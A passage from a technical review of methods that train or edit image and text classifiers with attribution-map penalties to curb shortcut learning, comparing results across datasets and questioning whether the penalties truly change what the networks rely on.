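Other figures in the paper make it less clear that better evidence produced the gain. Most of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.3%, while accuracy on questions about numbers fell slightly. The rank correlation between the network's scores and the human scores rose only from 0.007 to 0.06, a very small change to explain a gain of seven points. When the researchers used HINT for image captioning, the correlation rose more, from 0.008 to 0.17, but the captions hardly improved. Researchers who later re-examined the gain on VQA-CP questioned whether the human maps had caused it at all.

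### Region contributions and influence functions

In 2020 Rieger and colleagues proposed CDEP, which penalises the contribution of a whole region, whereas the 2017 penalty adds up squared sensitivities pixel by pixel. CDEP uses contextual decomposition, a method that follows a marked region through the network layer by layer and splits the final score into the parts due to the region and to the rest of the image. The penalty is the absolute difference between the region's part and the value it should have, which is zero for a region that should not matter.

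Shao and colleagues (2021) proposed "right for better reasons" (RBR), which constrains influence functions. An influence function estimates how a trained network would change if it were retrained with a training example slightly altered. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) write the penalty in the same form as the 2017 one, but replace the input gradient with the influence function. Friedrich and colleagues found that the second-order derivatives this requires made training slow and unstable, and they had to cap the loss to stop the gradients from exploding.

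### The Energy loss

In 2023 Rao, Böhle and colleagues, in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, turned a measure of conformity directly into a loss. Let $M$ be 1 inside a box drawn around the object and 0 outside it, and let $A^+$ be the positive part of the attribution map for the object's class. The Energy loss is the negative of the share of positive evidence that lies inside the box:

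$$L_{\text{energy}} = -\,\frac{\sum_{h,w} M_{hw}\,A^+_{hw}}{\sum_{h,w} A^+_{hw}}.$$

If the parts outside the box should be irrelevant, this share is one minus the quantity used to measure conformity in the first section. Because the share is a ratio, a network cannot improve it by becoming less sensitive to everything, as it can with the 2017 penalty.

Rao and colleagues compared it with three other losses, which they computed on maps scaled to a maximum of 1. The L1 loss is the average absolute difference between the map and the box. A pixel-wise cross-entropy penalises low importance inside the box, and a normalised version of the 2017 penalty adds up the squared importance outside the box. An invented image with four parts shows how they differ. The box covers the first two parts, but the first contains the bird and the second only background.

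| Importance of the four parts | Energy | L1 | Pixel-wise cross-entropy | Normalised 2017 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the bird: 1, 0.1, 0, 0 | −1 | 0.23 | 1.15 | 0 |
| The whole box: 1, 1, 0, 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole image: 1, 1, 1, 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

The L1 loss and the cross-entropy are lower when the network uses the background inside the box as well as the bird. The cross-entropy does not penalise evidence outside the box. The Energy loss and the normalised 2017 penalty do not depend on where in the box the evidence lies.

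The researchers fine-tuned networks on PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, two collections of photographs that often show several kinds of object. The Energy loss gave the best trade-off between classification and the share of evidence inside the boxes, while L1 gave the best overlap between maps and boxes. These results are partly circular, because each loss did best on the measure it most resembles. But on test images that also had exact object outlines, the Energy loss concentrated more of the evidence within the boxes on the object itself than L1 did.

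Better conformity usually came with somewhat worse classification. Rao and colleagues point out that the training and test photographs were similar, so background that helped in training also helped in testing, and the penalty discouraged its use. A few networks improved on both counts. In one case the share of evidence inside the boxes rose by 7.2 percentage points and the F1 score, which combines missed labels and false ones, rose by 1.4. Constraining the map at an intermediate layer of the network made training 1.7 times faster than constraining it at the input, with similar gains in the input-level maps.

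### Six methods on three datasets

Friedrich and colleagues compared the 2017 penalty, its Grad-CAM version, RBR, CDEP, HINT and a method called counterexamples. With counterexamples, a person marks the shortcut in a training image, and the training set gains a copy with random values in the marked pixels. The researchers tested the methods on Decoy MNIST, Decoy Fashion-MNIST (which has clothing instead of digits), and photographs of skin lesions from ISIC 2019. Some of these photographs show a coloured patch beside the lesion, and a classifier can use the patch as a shortcut.

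They also measured how much of the shortcut's area was active on an attribution map. They counted a pixel as active if its importance was above a threshold, which could be the average over all the test maps. The table shows test accuracy on each dataset, followed by the active area of the coloured patches on three kinds of map, all as percentages.

| Method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | Skin lesions | Patch area, input gradient | Patch area, Grad-CAM | Patch area, LIME |
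|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| 2017 penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |
| Grad-CAM version | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |
| RBR | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 | 17.2 | 28.5 | 58.0 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 | 25.5 | 5.4 | 67.4 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 | 31.1 | 22.0 | 60.9 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 32.7 | 36.6 | 61.5 |

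RBR had the highest accuracy on the digits, by a tiny margin, and the lowest on the skin lesions. The Grad-CAM version recovered only part of the lost accuracy on clothing, but it left the smallest active patch area on all three maps. CDEP came second on the skin lesions when the researchers measured patch area with Grad-CAM, but it did worse than no correction when they used LIME. Which method is best therefore depends on the dataset and the map.

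A penalty also tends to look most effective on the kind of map it constrains. On both decoy datasets, the 2017 penalty reduced the active area of the grey squares to 0.0% on input gradients, but left it at 13% to 32% on the other maps. Test accuracy had recovered completely, so the network may have relied on the squares less than those other maps suggested.

No method raised accuracy on the skin lesions, but the researchers had left photographs with patches out of the test set. A network that treats a patch as a sign of a harmless lesion cannot make that mistake when there are no patches, so this test could reveal little about the shortcut. Friedrich and colleagues take the smaller patch areas as evidence that the methods worked, but those areas come only from attribution maps.

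To test whether the content of the masks mattered, they also trained with arbitrary masks that covered neither the object nor the grey square. Such masks should give the same accuracy as training without a penalty. With CDEP, they raised accuracy on Decoy MNIST by 17.8 points, almost as much as the 18.2 points from correct masks, so most of the gain did not depend on marking the shortcut. With RBR, they lowered accuracy by 22.1 points on the digits and 37.3 on the clothing. With the 2017 penalty, accuracy changed by only 3.3 and 1.4 points. That penalty also kept most of its benefit when the mask covered only half of the square.

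The failure of HINT on the clothing images is harder to interpret. Friedrich and colleagues replaced the original ranking loss with the squared difference between the map and the mask. This version did not help with complete masks, but accuracy rose by 21 points with masks covering only half the relevant area. The failure may therefore be due more to difficulties in training than to the idea of rewarding good evidence.

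### Fewer and rougher annotations

Rao and colleagues used bounding boxes, rectangles that are much quicker to draw than exact outlines. On PASCAL VOC, boxes for 1% of the training images (25 photographs) raised the share of evidence inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points and lowered F1 by 0.3. Boxes for 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes for all of them. Making the boxes less accurate, by enlarging them by up to 50% during training, hardly changed the results with the Energy loss but clearly worsened them with L1, which pushes the network to use whatever the box contains.

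To measure the effect on accuracy, Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, where every training image shows a waterbird on water or a land bird on land. In the test set, birds also appear on the other background. With bounding boxes for 1% of the training images, accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the Energy loss and to 51.1% with the L1 loss. The researchers then trained the network to identify the background instead, with a penalty for using the bird, and accuracy for the same group rose from 56.6% to 62.8% with the Energy loss. The same annotations could therefore steer the network towards either the bird or the background, although even with the Energy loss it still misclassified 44% of waterbirds on land in the original task.

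TIDE, a method that combines training with a check at inference, reduces the need for hand-drawn masks by using an image-generating model to help produce its annotations. Someone still has to choose which object or part should matter, because a machine-made mask is useful only if it marks the right one.

### Feedback while the network trains

Annotators who work in advance don't know where the network will go wrong. In explanatory interactive learning, the network first makes a prediction, and a person sees the prediction with its attribution map and corrects either one. Training then continues with the correction, applied through a penalty or counterexamples. Friedrich and colleagues simulated this process with ready-made masks instead of human participants. The 2017 penalty needed a few dozen masks to overcome the grey squares, while counterexamples needed many more.

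A developer who finds a shortcut usually already has a trained network. Friedrich and colleagues therefore let networks learn the grey squares for 50 passes through the data before turning on the corrections. All methods except CDEP and RBR recovered the lost accuracy, although accuracy first fell sharply with the 2017 penalty. Feedback can also expose a shortcut that nobody had marked. When the researchers penalised the coloured patches on skin photographs, the new maps highlighted dark corners in some images. An annotator can then add the corners to the next mask, but the penalty may have moved the network from one shortcut to another.

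In *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization* (2021), Zunino, Bargal and colleagues gave feedback automatically and without a penalty term. Several of them had worked on Guided Zoom, the best-known test-time check. They wanted a network trained on one kind of image to work on others, such as sketches. Randomly changing the colours and contrast of training images helps, but not when footballs almost always appear on grass, because the grass stays in the picture.

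In every fifth pass through the training data, their procedure computes a Grad-CAM map for the correct class of each image. If the map's highest point lies on the object, the procedure keeps all regions with a value above zero. Otherwise it keeps only the area inside an outline of the object that a person has drawn. It then multiplies the activations of the network's last convolutional block by this mask, which sets everything outside the mask to zero. The network has to classify the image from what remains, and the procedure updates the weights. In the other passes the network trains normally, and it needs no mask at test time. The rule is lenient, because if the highest point is on the football, any grass that the map also highlights stays in.

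The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on about 25,000 images from MS COCO, and separately on about 11,000 from PASCAL VOC. They tested the networks on six kinds of image that were not in the training data: computer graphics, clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches. They report better generalisation to these domains, with no noticeable drop in performance on the original photographs. The method required an outline of the object in every training image, which takes much more annotation work than the 25 boxes Rao and colleagues used.

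### eX2L: keeping away from the evidence for the confounder

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, replace the mask with a second network. They need one extra label per image, which names the confounder, such as the type of background. While the main network learns to predict the class $y$, the second learns to predict the confounder $c$. Each has a Grad-CAM map for its own correct label, and the loss penalises similarity between the two:

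$$L = L_{\text{class}}(x,y) + \lambda_c\,L_{\text{conf}}(x,c) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,S\big(G^{y}(x),\,G^{c}(x)\big).$$

Here $G^y$ and $G^c$ are the two maps and $S$ measures their similarity. If the second network identifies a lake from the water, the penalty pushes the bird classifier's evidence away from the water. Medina and colleagues treat the gradients inside Grad-CAM as fixed numbers during the update, which avoids second derivatives. Training still takes about twice as long as usual because there are two networks.

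The penalty updates both networks, so it can also fall because the second network changes its evidence. If that network learned to recognise the lake from the shoreline, the bird classifier could keep using the water. Separating the maps by location is also poorly suited to cases where the confounder and the object share pixels. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to predict hair colour and the confounder is gender, but predicting either one uses the hair. Medina and colleagues found that strict pixel-by-pixel comparison did worse there than softer measures of similarity.

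The experiments compared eX2L with plain training and several earlier methods, using three random starts for each. GroupDRO, which minimises the loss on whichever group does worst, is a useful comparison because, like eX2L, it sampled equally from every combination of class and confounder. Plain training sampled at random. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in percent. The eX2L column shows the version that measures similarity as the negative average absolute difference between the maps.

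| Dataset | Plain training | GroupDRO | eX2L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 25.1 | 63.8 | 67.6 |
| Waterbirds | 23.7 | 86.0 | 87.5 |
| Spawrious, easy | 84.1 | 90.3 | 88.1 |
| Spawrious, hard | 54.9 | 54.4 | 66.3 |
| CelebA | 39.6 | 84.1 | 82.6 |

Spawrious contains generated pictures of dogs, with each breed shown against different backgrounds in training and testing. eX2L's advantage is clearest on the hard version, but the standard deviation over the three runs was 8.7 points. The results also depended strongly on the similarity measure. Three of the five versions that Medina and colleagues evaluated fully did worse than plain training on the hard dataset, and one reached only 38.0%. With ConvNeXt-Base, a more modern network, the best version was 16.0 points ahead of plain training but only 2.8 ahead of GroupDRO.

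Balanced sampling accounts for much of eX2L's improvement over plain training. In a preliminary test on Waterbirds, one version of eX2L reached 85.7% on the worst group of the validation data with balanced sampling and 18.1% with random sampling. Balancing works only if the training data contain exceptions to the shortcut. In the two environments that Medina and colleagues constructed, 6% and 8% of the images showed waterbirds on land. Waterbirds-100 has no such images in training, so eX2L's 87.5% does not show that it is better than the method of Rao and colleagues, which reached 56.1% on that dataset. Under a perfect correlation, the class and the confounder have the same labels, so the two networks in eX2L would be learning the same task, though a box around the bird would still distinguish it from the water.

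### Editing a network after training

A developer may not want to retrain a network. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, instead change the weights of one layer at a time. Their method needs as little as one image from which a person has removed the shortcut, and it uses the network's own response to that cleaned image as the target.

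Their method treats a layer as a memory. A vector of features $k$ enters it, and the weights $W$ turn this into an output $v = Wk$. Let $k^*$ be the features that the image with the shortcut produces, and $v^*$ the output that the cleaned image produces. The edit adds a simple matrix to the weights so that $k^*$ leads to $v^*$:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top .$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the features that normally enter the layer, and the vector $\Lambda$ sets the change in the output. For any other input $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda\,(k^{*\top}C^{-1}k)$. The bracketed factor is small when $k$ has little in common with $k^*$, so the edit mostly leaves the outputs for other inputs unchanged. The edit also does not need to add new knowledge, since the network already responds correctly to the cleaned image.

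Yang and colleagues use attribution to choose which layer to edit. They gradually turn the image with the shortcut into the cleaned one and add up the gradients along the way. Each layer's attributions sum to the same total, the change in the network's output, so the layers can be compared. They edit the layer where these attributions, combined with the direction of the possible edit, are largest, and repeat the search until the gap between the predictions for the two images is small enough or overall accuracy has dropped by more than a set amount.

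In a CIFAR-10 test, the researchers added a pattern to half of the training images of one class. The trained network classified test images of that class with 94.4% accuracy without the pattern and 100% with it. After edits based on 20 cleaned images, these accuracies were 94.3% and 94.4%, and accuracy over all classes remained at 94.0%. With one cleaned image, a gap of 1.9 points remained between accuracy with and without the pattern. Fine-tuning the last convolutional layer on 20 cleaned images widened the gap to 10.7 points.

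They also tested the method on skin lesions with coloured patches, a shortcut that was not artificial. Unlike Friedrich and colleagues, they included images with patches in the test. The original network classified 87.5% of harmless lesions correctly when a patch was present and 61.5% when it was not. After edits with ten cleaned images, the figures were 62.5% and 61.0%, so the patch had little effect on the network's answer, but the network was no better at recognising harmless lesions without a patch. Editing only the last layer left a gap of 4.5 points. A-ClArC, an earlier method that adds a correcting module to the network, left a gap of 5 points with 20 cleaned images.

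These skin-lesion results give more direct evidence of a change in reliance than the patch areas reported by Friedrich and colleagues, because they come from comparing predictions with and without the shortcut. They do not show that editing is better than a training penalty, since editing was compared only with fine-tuning and A-ClArC. Editing requires someone to know what the shortcut is and remove it convincingly from at least one image. Yang and colleagues did this by covering the patches with skin from elsewhere in the photograph, which would be much harder if the shortcut were the water behind a duck.

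## Does the penalty change what the model relies on?

After training with a penalty, a network usually has attribution maps that avoid the masked parts, and it often does better on test images where the shortcut no longer works. The argument that it has therefore learned to rely on better evidence needs four assumptions:

1. The attribution map is faithful, so a change in the map reflects a change in what the network computes.
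2. If the masked parts have little importance at the training examples, the network does not rely on them for other inputs either.
3. The prior mask marks the right parts.
4. Any gain in accuracy comes from the better evidence, and not from general regularisation (anything that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely) or from the extra supervision in the masks.

Each assumption holds in some experiments and fails in others.

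### Changing the map without changing the evidence

The obvious way to test faithfulness is to penalise one kind of map and then look at another. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, did this with transformers that classify sentences as positive or negative. Annotations in the training data marked the words that justify each label, and the penalty compared these words with the attention weights in the network's last layer. Agreement, measured as the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, rose from 35.6% without the penalty to 78.6% with it.

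The penalty barely changed other maps of the same networks. DecompX, a method that follows each word's contribution through all the layers, gave 57.5% agreement without the penalty and 57.8% with it. The attention itself changed only in the last layer. By that layer, the vector at each position already contains information from other words, so a network can attend to the "right" positions and still use the wrong words. More generally, training can change a map without changing the predictions.

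This loophole is narrower when the penalised map covers the whole network. Ferreira and colleagues also penalised attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers. With an ordinary penalty, agreement rose only from 27.9% to 28.7%, because settings that preserved accuracy left the penalty far from its minimum. They then constrained the penalty to stay close to its minimum and optimised accuracy within that limit. Agreement rose to 89.1% on rollout and to 81.3% on DecompX, which was not in the loss. A penalty can therefore change the evidence used throughout a network, although here this required a strict constraint and reduced accuracy somewhat.

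How well a map's agreement with human annotations predicts accuracy also depends on how faithful the map is. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) analysed four million predictions from networks that answer questions about pictures. They grouped the predictions by the faithfulness of each map, which they measured by keeping or removing the regions it ranked highest. In the most faithful group, about 90% of answers were correct when the map agreed fully with the human annotation, and about 12.5% when it agreed least. In the least faithful group, agreement had essentially no relationship with accuracy. These results are correlational, so they do not show that making a map match the annotation more closely improves accuracy.

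It is hard to tell a faithful map from an unfaithful one because researchers rarely know what a network really uses. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained two models for which they did know, using grids of coloured shapes and questions such as whether there is a red circle to the left of a blue pentagon. One model was trained on scenes where red circles also appear in the wrong places, so it has to use position to answer. The other can ignore the words "left of", because red circles appear only in the right places in its training scenes. Widely used explanation methods for models that combine images and text failed to distinguish the two models. The result does not directly concern input gradients on an image classifier, but it is a reason not to treat a clean map as proof that a penalty worked.

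### Flat at the training examples, steep in between

Even a perfectly accurate gradient describes the network only in the immediate neighbourhood of one input. Let $x$ be a masked feature, such as a coloured patch that is absent ($x=0$) or present ($x=1$) in every training image, and suppose that the network's output depends on it as

$$f(x) = s\big(20(x-0.5)\big), \qquad f'(x) = 20\,f(x)\,\big(1-f(x)\big),$$

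where $s$ is the logistic function, $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $x=0$ the output is 0.000045 and the slope is about 0.0009. At $x=1$ the output is 0.99995 and the slope is the same. A penalty on the squared slope comes to less than 0.000001 per example, so even a weight of 1,000 adds less than 0.001 to the loss. Yet the patch alone moves the output from almost 0 to almost 1. The slope reaches 5 halfway between, where there are no training examples.

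The 2017 penalty of Ross and colleagues would detect this function if $f$ were the network's final probability. It uses the slope of the summed log probabilities, which is $20(1-2f)$, or about 20 in size at both ends. But the same step can occur earlier in the network. If the score before the final conversion to probabilities is $8f(x)-4$, the score runs from −4 to 4 and the probability from 0.02 to 0.98. The slope of the summed log probabilities is only about 0.007 at each end, and its square is about 0.00005.

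Training does find such solutions, at least in small examples. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, fitted a three-layer network to points with two features and penalised the gradient with respect to the irrelevant one. The resulting boundary ran parallel to the irrelevant axis at every training point, as the penalty required, but curved in between. Strong weight decay, which discourages the large weights that a steep step needs, straightened the boundary, but it also smooths the network's response to relevant features.

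Heo and colleagues proved a related result for Gaussian process regression, a method that infers a smooth function from data points. They set the slope for the irrelevant feature to zero at every training point. Moving that feature by a distance $\delta$ still changed the output by at least an amount proportional to $\delta$ and to the expected value of $1/\ell^2$, where $\ell$ is the distance over which the function can vary. Making this bound small requires allowing only very smooth functions. Gaussian process regression can require smoothness for the irrelevant feature alone, but a deep network has no separate smoothness setting for each feature.

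Their remedy is to change the masked features during training and require the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big[\,\ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big) + \gamma \max_{|\epsilon_d|\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x_n+\epsilon\odot m_n),y_n\big)\Big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual loss, $\gamma$ weights the second term, $m_n$ is 1 on the masked features and 0 elsewhere, and $\kappa$ limits how far each masked feature can move. In the patch example, an image of the first class with $x=0$ has a loss of 0.000045. With $\kappa=1$, the worst change takes $x$ to 1 and the loss rises to 10. With $\kappa=0.3$, the loss reaches only 0.018. $\kappa$ has to be large enough to cover the values the feature can actually take, or the second term misses the step.

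Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network. Heo and colleagues tried random noise, a gradient-based search for the worst change, and interval bounds, which pass a range of inputs through the network to calculate limits on its outputs. The interval bounds are guaranteed to hold, but they work badly in large networks.

Perturbation has its own weakness when many features are irrelevant. Suppose that in training each of $D$ masked features equals the correct answer, while the one genuine feature equals the answer plus noise of variance $1/K$. If training adds independent noise of variance 1 to every masked feature, the best linear model gives the masked features a combined weight of $D/(D+K)$. With $K=10$, that is 50% for 10 masked features and 99% for 1,000. Averaging many masked features cancels most of the added noise, so together they still predict the answer better than the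 genuine feature does.

The table shows accuracy on the worst group of test images, in percent. Heo and colleagues used a harder version of Decoy MNIST than the original. Half of every image is a coloured area, and the two halves randomly swap places. The colour reveals the label in training but belongs to a different digit in testing. The plant task is to tell diseased leaves from healthy ones, and the test images have a uniform background.

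| Method | Decoy MNIST | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| 2017 penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Worst-case search | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Worst-case search and 2017 penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Interval bounds and 2017 penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

On Decoy MNIST neither approach was enough alone, apparently because each left the gradient on the coloured half too large, either in absolute terms or relative to the gradient on the digit. With the 2017 penalty, the typical gradient on the coloured half was only 0.0023, but this was still 26% of the gradient on the digit. The penalty had made the network less sensitive to everything. With interval bounds, the gradient on the coloured half was only 5% of the gradient on the digit, but its absolute size was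 6.7. Combining the two methods kept both the absolute size and the percentage low.

These results are good evidence that the models' reliance on the shortcut changed, because the researchers altered or removed the shortcut in the test images. However, blanking the background of the plant images resembles the perturbations used in training, so that test may favour the perturbation methods. The skin lesion results show that the change can also reduce accuracy on some images. The 2017 penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. Adding the worst-case search to the penalty gave 69.6% on harmless lesions without a patch and 70.4% on cancers. Accuracy on harmless lesions with a patch stayed at about 99% in both cases. Some of the gap between harmless lesions with and without a patch may have nothing to do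 with the patch, since Heo and colleagues note that the photographs with patches tend to be at a smaller scale and may be easier.

### What a mask saves and what a wrong one costs

A mask makes the network worse if it covers genuine evidence, and the network can still use any shortcut the mask misses. A good mask helps by narrowing the range of models that training can choose from. In *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023) worked out when this reduces the number of labelled examples needed.

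They treat the explanation as a constraint. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all models that training could produce, and let $\phi(h,x)$ measure how badly model $h$ violates the constraint on input $x$. Annotators provide the constraint for $k$ examples, and training may choose only models whose average violation on them is at most $\tau$. If $h$ is the model that fits $n$ labelled examples best within this limit, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its true error satisfies

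$$\mathrm{err}(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}\big(h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon_k}\big) \;+\; 2R_n\big(\mathcal{H}_{\tau+\varepsilon_k}\big) \;+\; 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The first term on the right is the lowest error of any model that satisfies a slightly stricter constraint. $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the permitted models could fit random labels on $n$ examples. The last term depends on the number of labels but not on the constraint. The allowance $\varepsilon_k$ covers the difference between the $k$ annotated examples and new ones.

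If the best model is well within the constraint, the constraint leaves the first term unchanged and reduces the second, the complexity term. If the constraint excludes every good model, the first term is high and more labels cannot lower it. A slightly wrong constraint can still help when labels are scarce, because the complexity term is then large and reducing it may outweigh the added error.

For linear models, Pukdee and colleagues calculated the saving. Suppose that annotators know the direction of the ideal weights to within an angle $\tau$, and that the inputs are evenly spread over a sphere in $d$ dimensions. The constraint then multiplies the usual bound on complexity by

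$$p\sin\tau + \frac{1-p}{2}, \qquad p = \mathrm{erf}\Big(\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\sin\tau}{\sqrt{2}}\Big),$$

where erf is the error function. With 10,000 features and an angle of 0.1 radians (about six degrees), the factor is 0.1. Since the bound falls with the square root of $n$, one hundredth of the labels gives the same value for that term. With 100 features, the factor is 0.23. However, knowing the direction of the ideal weights is much more informative than a mask, which only states that some of them should be zero.

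The theory also partly supports extending the constraint beyond the training examples. For many kinds of constraint, a model that satisfies the constraint on enough examples will approximately satisfy it on average for new inputs from the same distribution. But this guarantee does not cover changes in the distribution, which is when shortcuts cause harm. For two-layer networks, the calculation of the saving assumes that the gradient is close to the ideal one almost everywhere, which excludes steps like the one in the patch example.

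In a synthetic test with two-layer networks and the exact target gradient for 20 inputs, adding a penalty to the loss did not reliably produce the right gradients on new inputs. Pukdee and colleagues did better by alternating between two steps. They first found a second model that satisfied the constraint and made predictions similar to the main model's on unlabelled data, then trained the main model on the labels and the second model's predictions. Even rough constraints helped with text. They derived gradients for 150 examples from simple rules, such as treating "delicious" in a restaurant review as a positive sign. Their method was more accurate than the alternatives at most of the label counts they tried.

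An annotation can also be correct but incomplete. In an experiment in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021), a text model could use either a feature that caused the label or an equally easy one that was only correlated with it. Explanations that pointed out the causal feature did not help, while explanations with complete information did. The model received these explanations as extra text in its input, so the finding may not apply to penalties.

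### Irrelevant cues that work as well as human ones

Training with random annotations is a simple way to test whether a gain in accuracy came from better evidence. If random annotations work as well as real ones, the content of the annotations cannot explain the gain. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran this test on HINT, which trains a network to rank image regions by importance as people do. They trained it once with the human importance scores inverted, so that the network had to favour irrelevant regions, and again with random scores that changed on every pass through the data. The table shows accuracy in percent.

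| Training | VQA-CP, training set | VQA-CP, test set | Standard VQA, validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visual cues | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant cues | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, changing random cues | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 |
| Zero answers for 1% of examples | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

All the cues gave the same gain on the VQA-CP test set. A related method called SCR also reached about 49% with human, irrelevant and random cues. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to the drop in training accuracy. Without HINT, the network learns which answers are common for each type of question. The extra loss makes it fit the training data less well and partly forget those common answers. This helps on VQA-CP, where the common answers change between training and test. On the standard dataset, these answers stay the same, so accuracy falls.

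They tested this explanation with a loss that contains no information about images. It pushes the network to give every possible answer a score of zero, including the correct one, on a fixed 1% of the training examples. The network trained with this loss reached 48.9% on the VQA-CP test set, slightly above HINT with human cues.

With human cues, the most sensitive region was among the three most relevant for 30% of HINT's correct answers, a higher share than with irrelevant or random cues. The human cues therefore improved the maps a little, but accuracy stayed the same. This finding does not extend to every penalty, because the 2017 penalty lost most of its benefit on Decoy MNIST when Friedrich and colleagues trained with arbitrary masks.

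Ying and colleagues answered Shrestha and colleagues with VisFIS, a method that passes the random-annotation test. One penalty aligns the map with the human annotation, and another pushes the importance of irrelevant regions towards zero. The network is also trained to answer correctly from the important regions alone and to be as uncertain as possible when it has only the unimportant ones. On CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of generated scenes with exact annotations, VisFIS raised accuracy under a changed distribution of answers from 36.8% to 43.8%. With random annotations, accuracy fell to 33.3%. The same pattern appeared on two datasets of ordinary photographs, with gains of two to three points.

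So the content of the annotations can matter, but the experiments give less support to penalties alone. Pushing irrelevant regions towards zero importance gave 38.9% accuracy. This was no better than removing random regions during training, which gave 39.1% and needs no annotations. Aligning the maps gave 41.6%. The full method had the highest accuracy, but its maps agreed less with the human annotations than the uncorrected network's did (rank correlation of 0.23 compared with 0.29).

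Ying and colleagues also tested whether measures of good reasoning predict how well a network copes with the changed distribution. One measure was how often the answer stayed the same when unimportant regions changed. Across their networks, ordinary test accuracy alone correlated at 0.863 with accuracy under the changed distribution. Adding the measures of reasoning gave 0.852. These measures therefore add little to ordinary accuracy for a developer who wants to predict whether a network will generalise.

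### Better reliance and worse generalisation in text classifiers

Explanation penalties often improve text classifiers on data from a new source, and researchers had usually assumed this was because the classifiers relied more on plausible words. Ferreira and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing classifiers that had only learned to produce better attention maps with classifiers that had changed throughout the network. The table shows averages over 15 training runs. Agreement is how well the DecompX attributions match the human annotations, and the last two columns give the F1 score on reviews from sources not used in training.

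| Training | Agreement, DecompX (%) | F1, Movies | F1, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 57.5 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Attention, ordinary penalty | 57.8 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| Attention, strict constraint | 56.8 | 90.6 | 94.5 |
| Rollout, ordinary penalty | 57.4 | 92.7 | 94.8 |
| Rollout, strict constraint | 81.3 | 89.6 | 92.4 |

The classifiers with the best F1 scores did not rely on plausible words more than the uncorrected ones did, and the one that clearly relied on them more had the lowest scores in the table. Ferreira and colleagues found similar results on two other sets of reviews, and agreement with the annotations did not predict which training runs would generalise well. Part of the average gain from the ordinary penalty came from avoiding a few very bad runs, which looks more like an effect of regularisation than of relying on better evidence.

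However, the strict constraint requires almost as much agreement as the network can produce, and a sentence may contain useful words that no annotator marked. A moderate increase in reliance might still help. The study also covers only sentiment and one pretrained network.

### Where Not to Learn: a penalty on sets of regions

In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the best reply so far to these criticisms. They penalise a different kind of map, compare this penalty with another way of using the same masks in training, and check the results with attribution methods not used in training.

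Their map comes from hiding parts of the image. The method divides an image into 50 regions and looks for a small set that supports the prediction. It gives a set of regions $S$ the score

$$F(S) = p(y \mid \text{only } S) + 1 - p(y \mid \text{everything except } S),$$

where $p(y \mid \cdot)$ is the network's probability for the correct class when only those regions are visible. The score is high if $S$ is enough for the prediction and the rest of the image is not. A greedy search adds one region at a time, each time choosing the one that raises the score most. Let $v_1$ be the first region it finds, $v_r$ the one at rank $r$, and $S_r$ the set of the first $r$ regions. The two added losses are

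$$L_{\text{dev}} = F(\{v_1\})\cdot \mathbf{1}[v_1 \text{ off the mask}], \qquad L_{\text{red}} = \sum_{r=2}^{k}\max\big(0,\,F(S_r)-F(S_{r-1})\big)\cdot\mathbf{1}[v_r \text{ off the mask}].$$

"Off the mask" means that the region overlaps too little with the outline of the object, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a photograph shows a duck on a pond. The network gives "duck" a probability of 0.7 when given only one patch of water and 0.8 when given everything else. The patch scores $0.7+1-0.8=0.9$. If the search ranks it first, the deviation loss is 0.9, and training makes the network less confident with the water alone and more confident without it. If the duck's bill ranks second and raises the score to 1.5, it adds nothing to the loss because it lies on the duck. If some reeds rank third and raise the score to 1.6, they add 0.1 to the redundancy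 loss.

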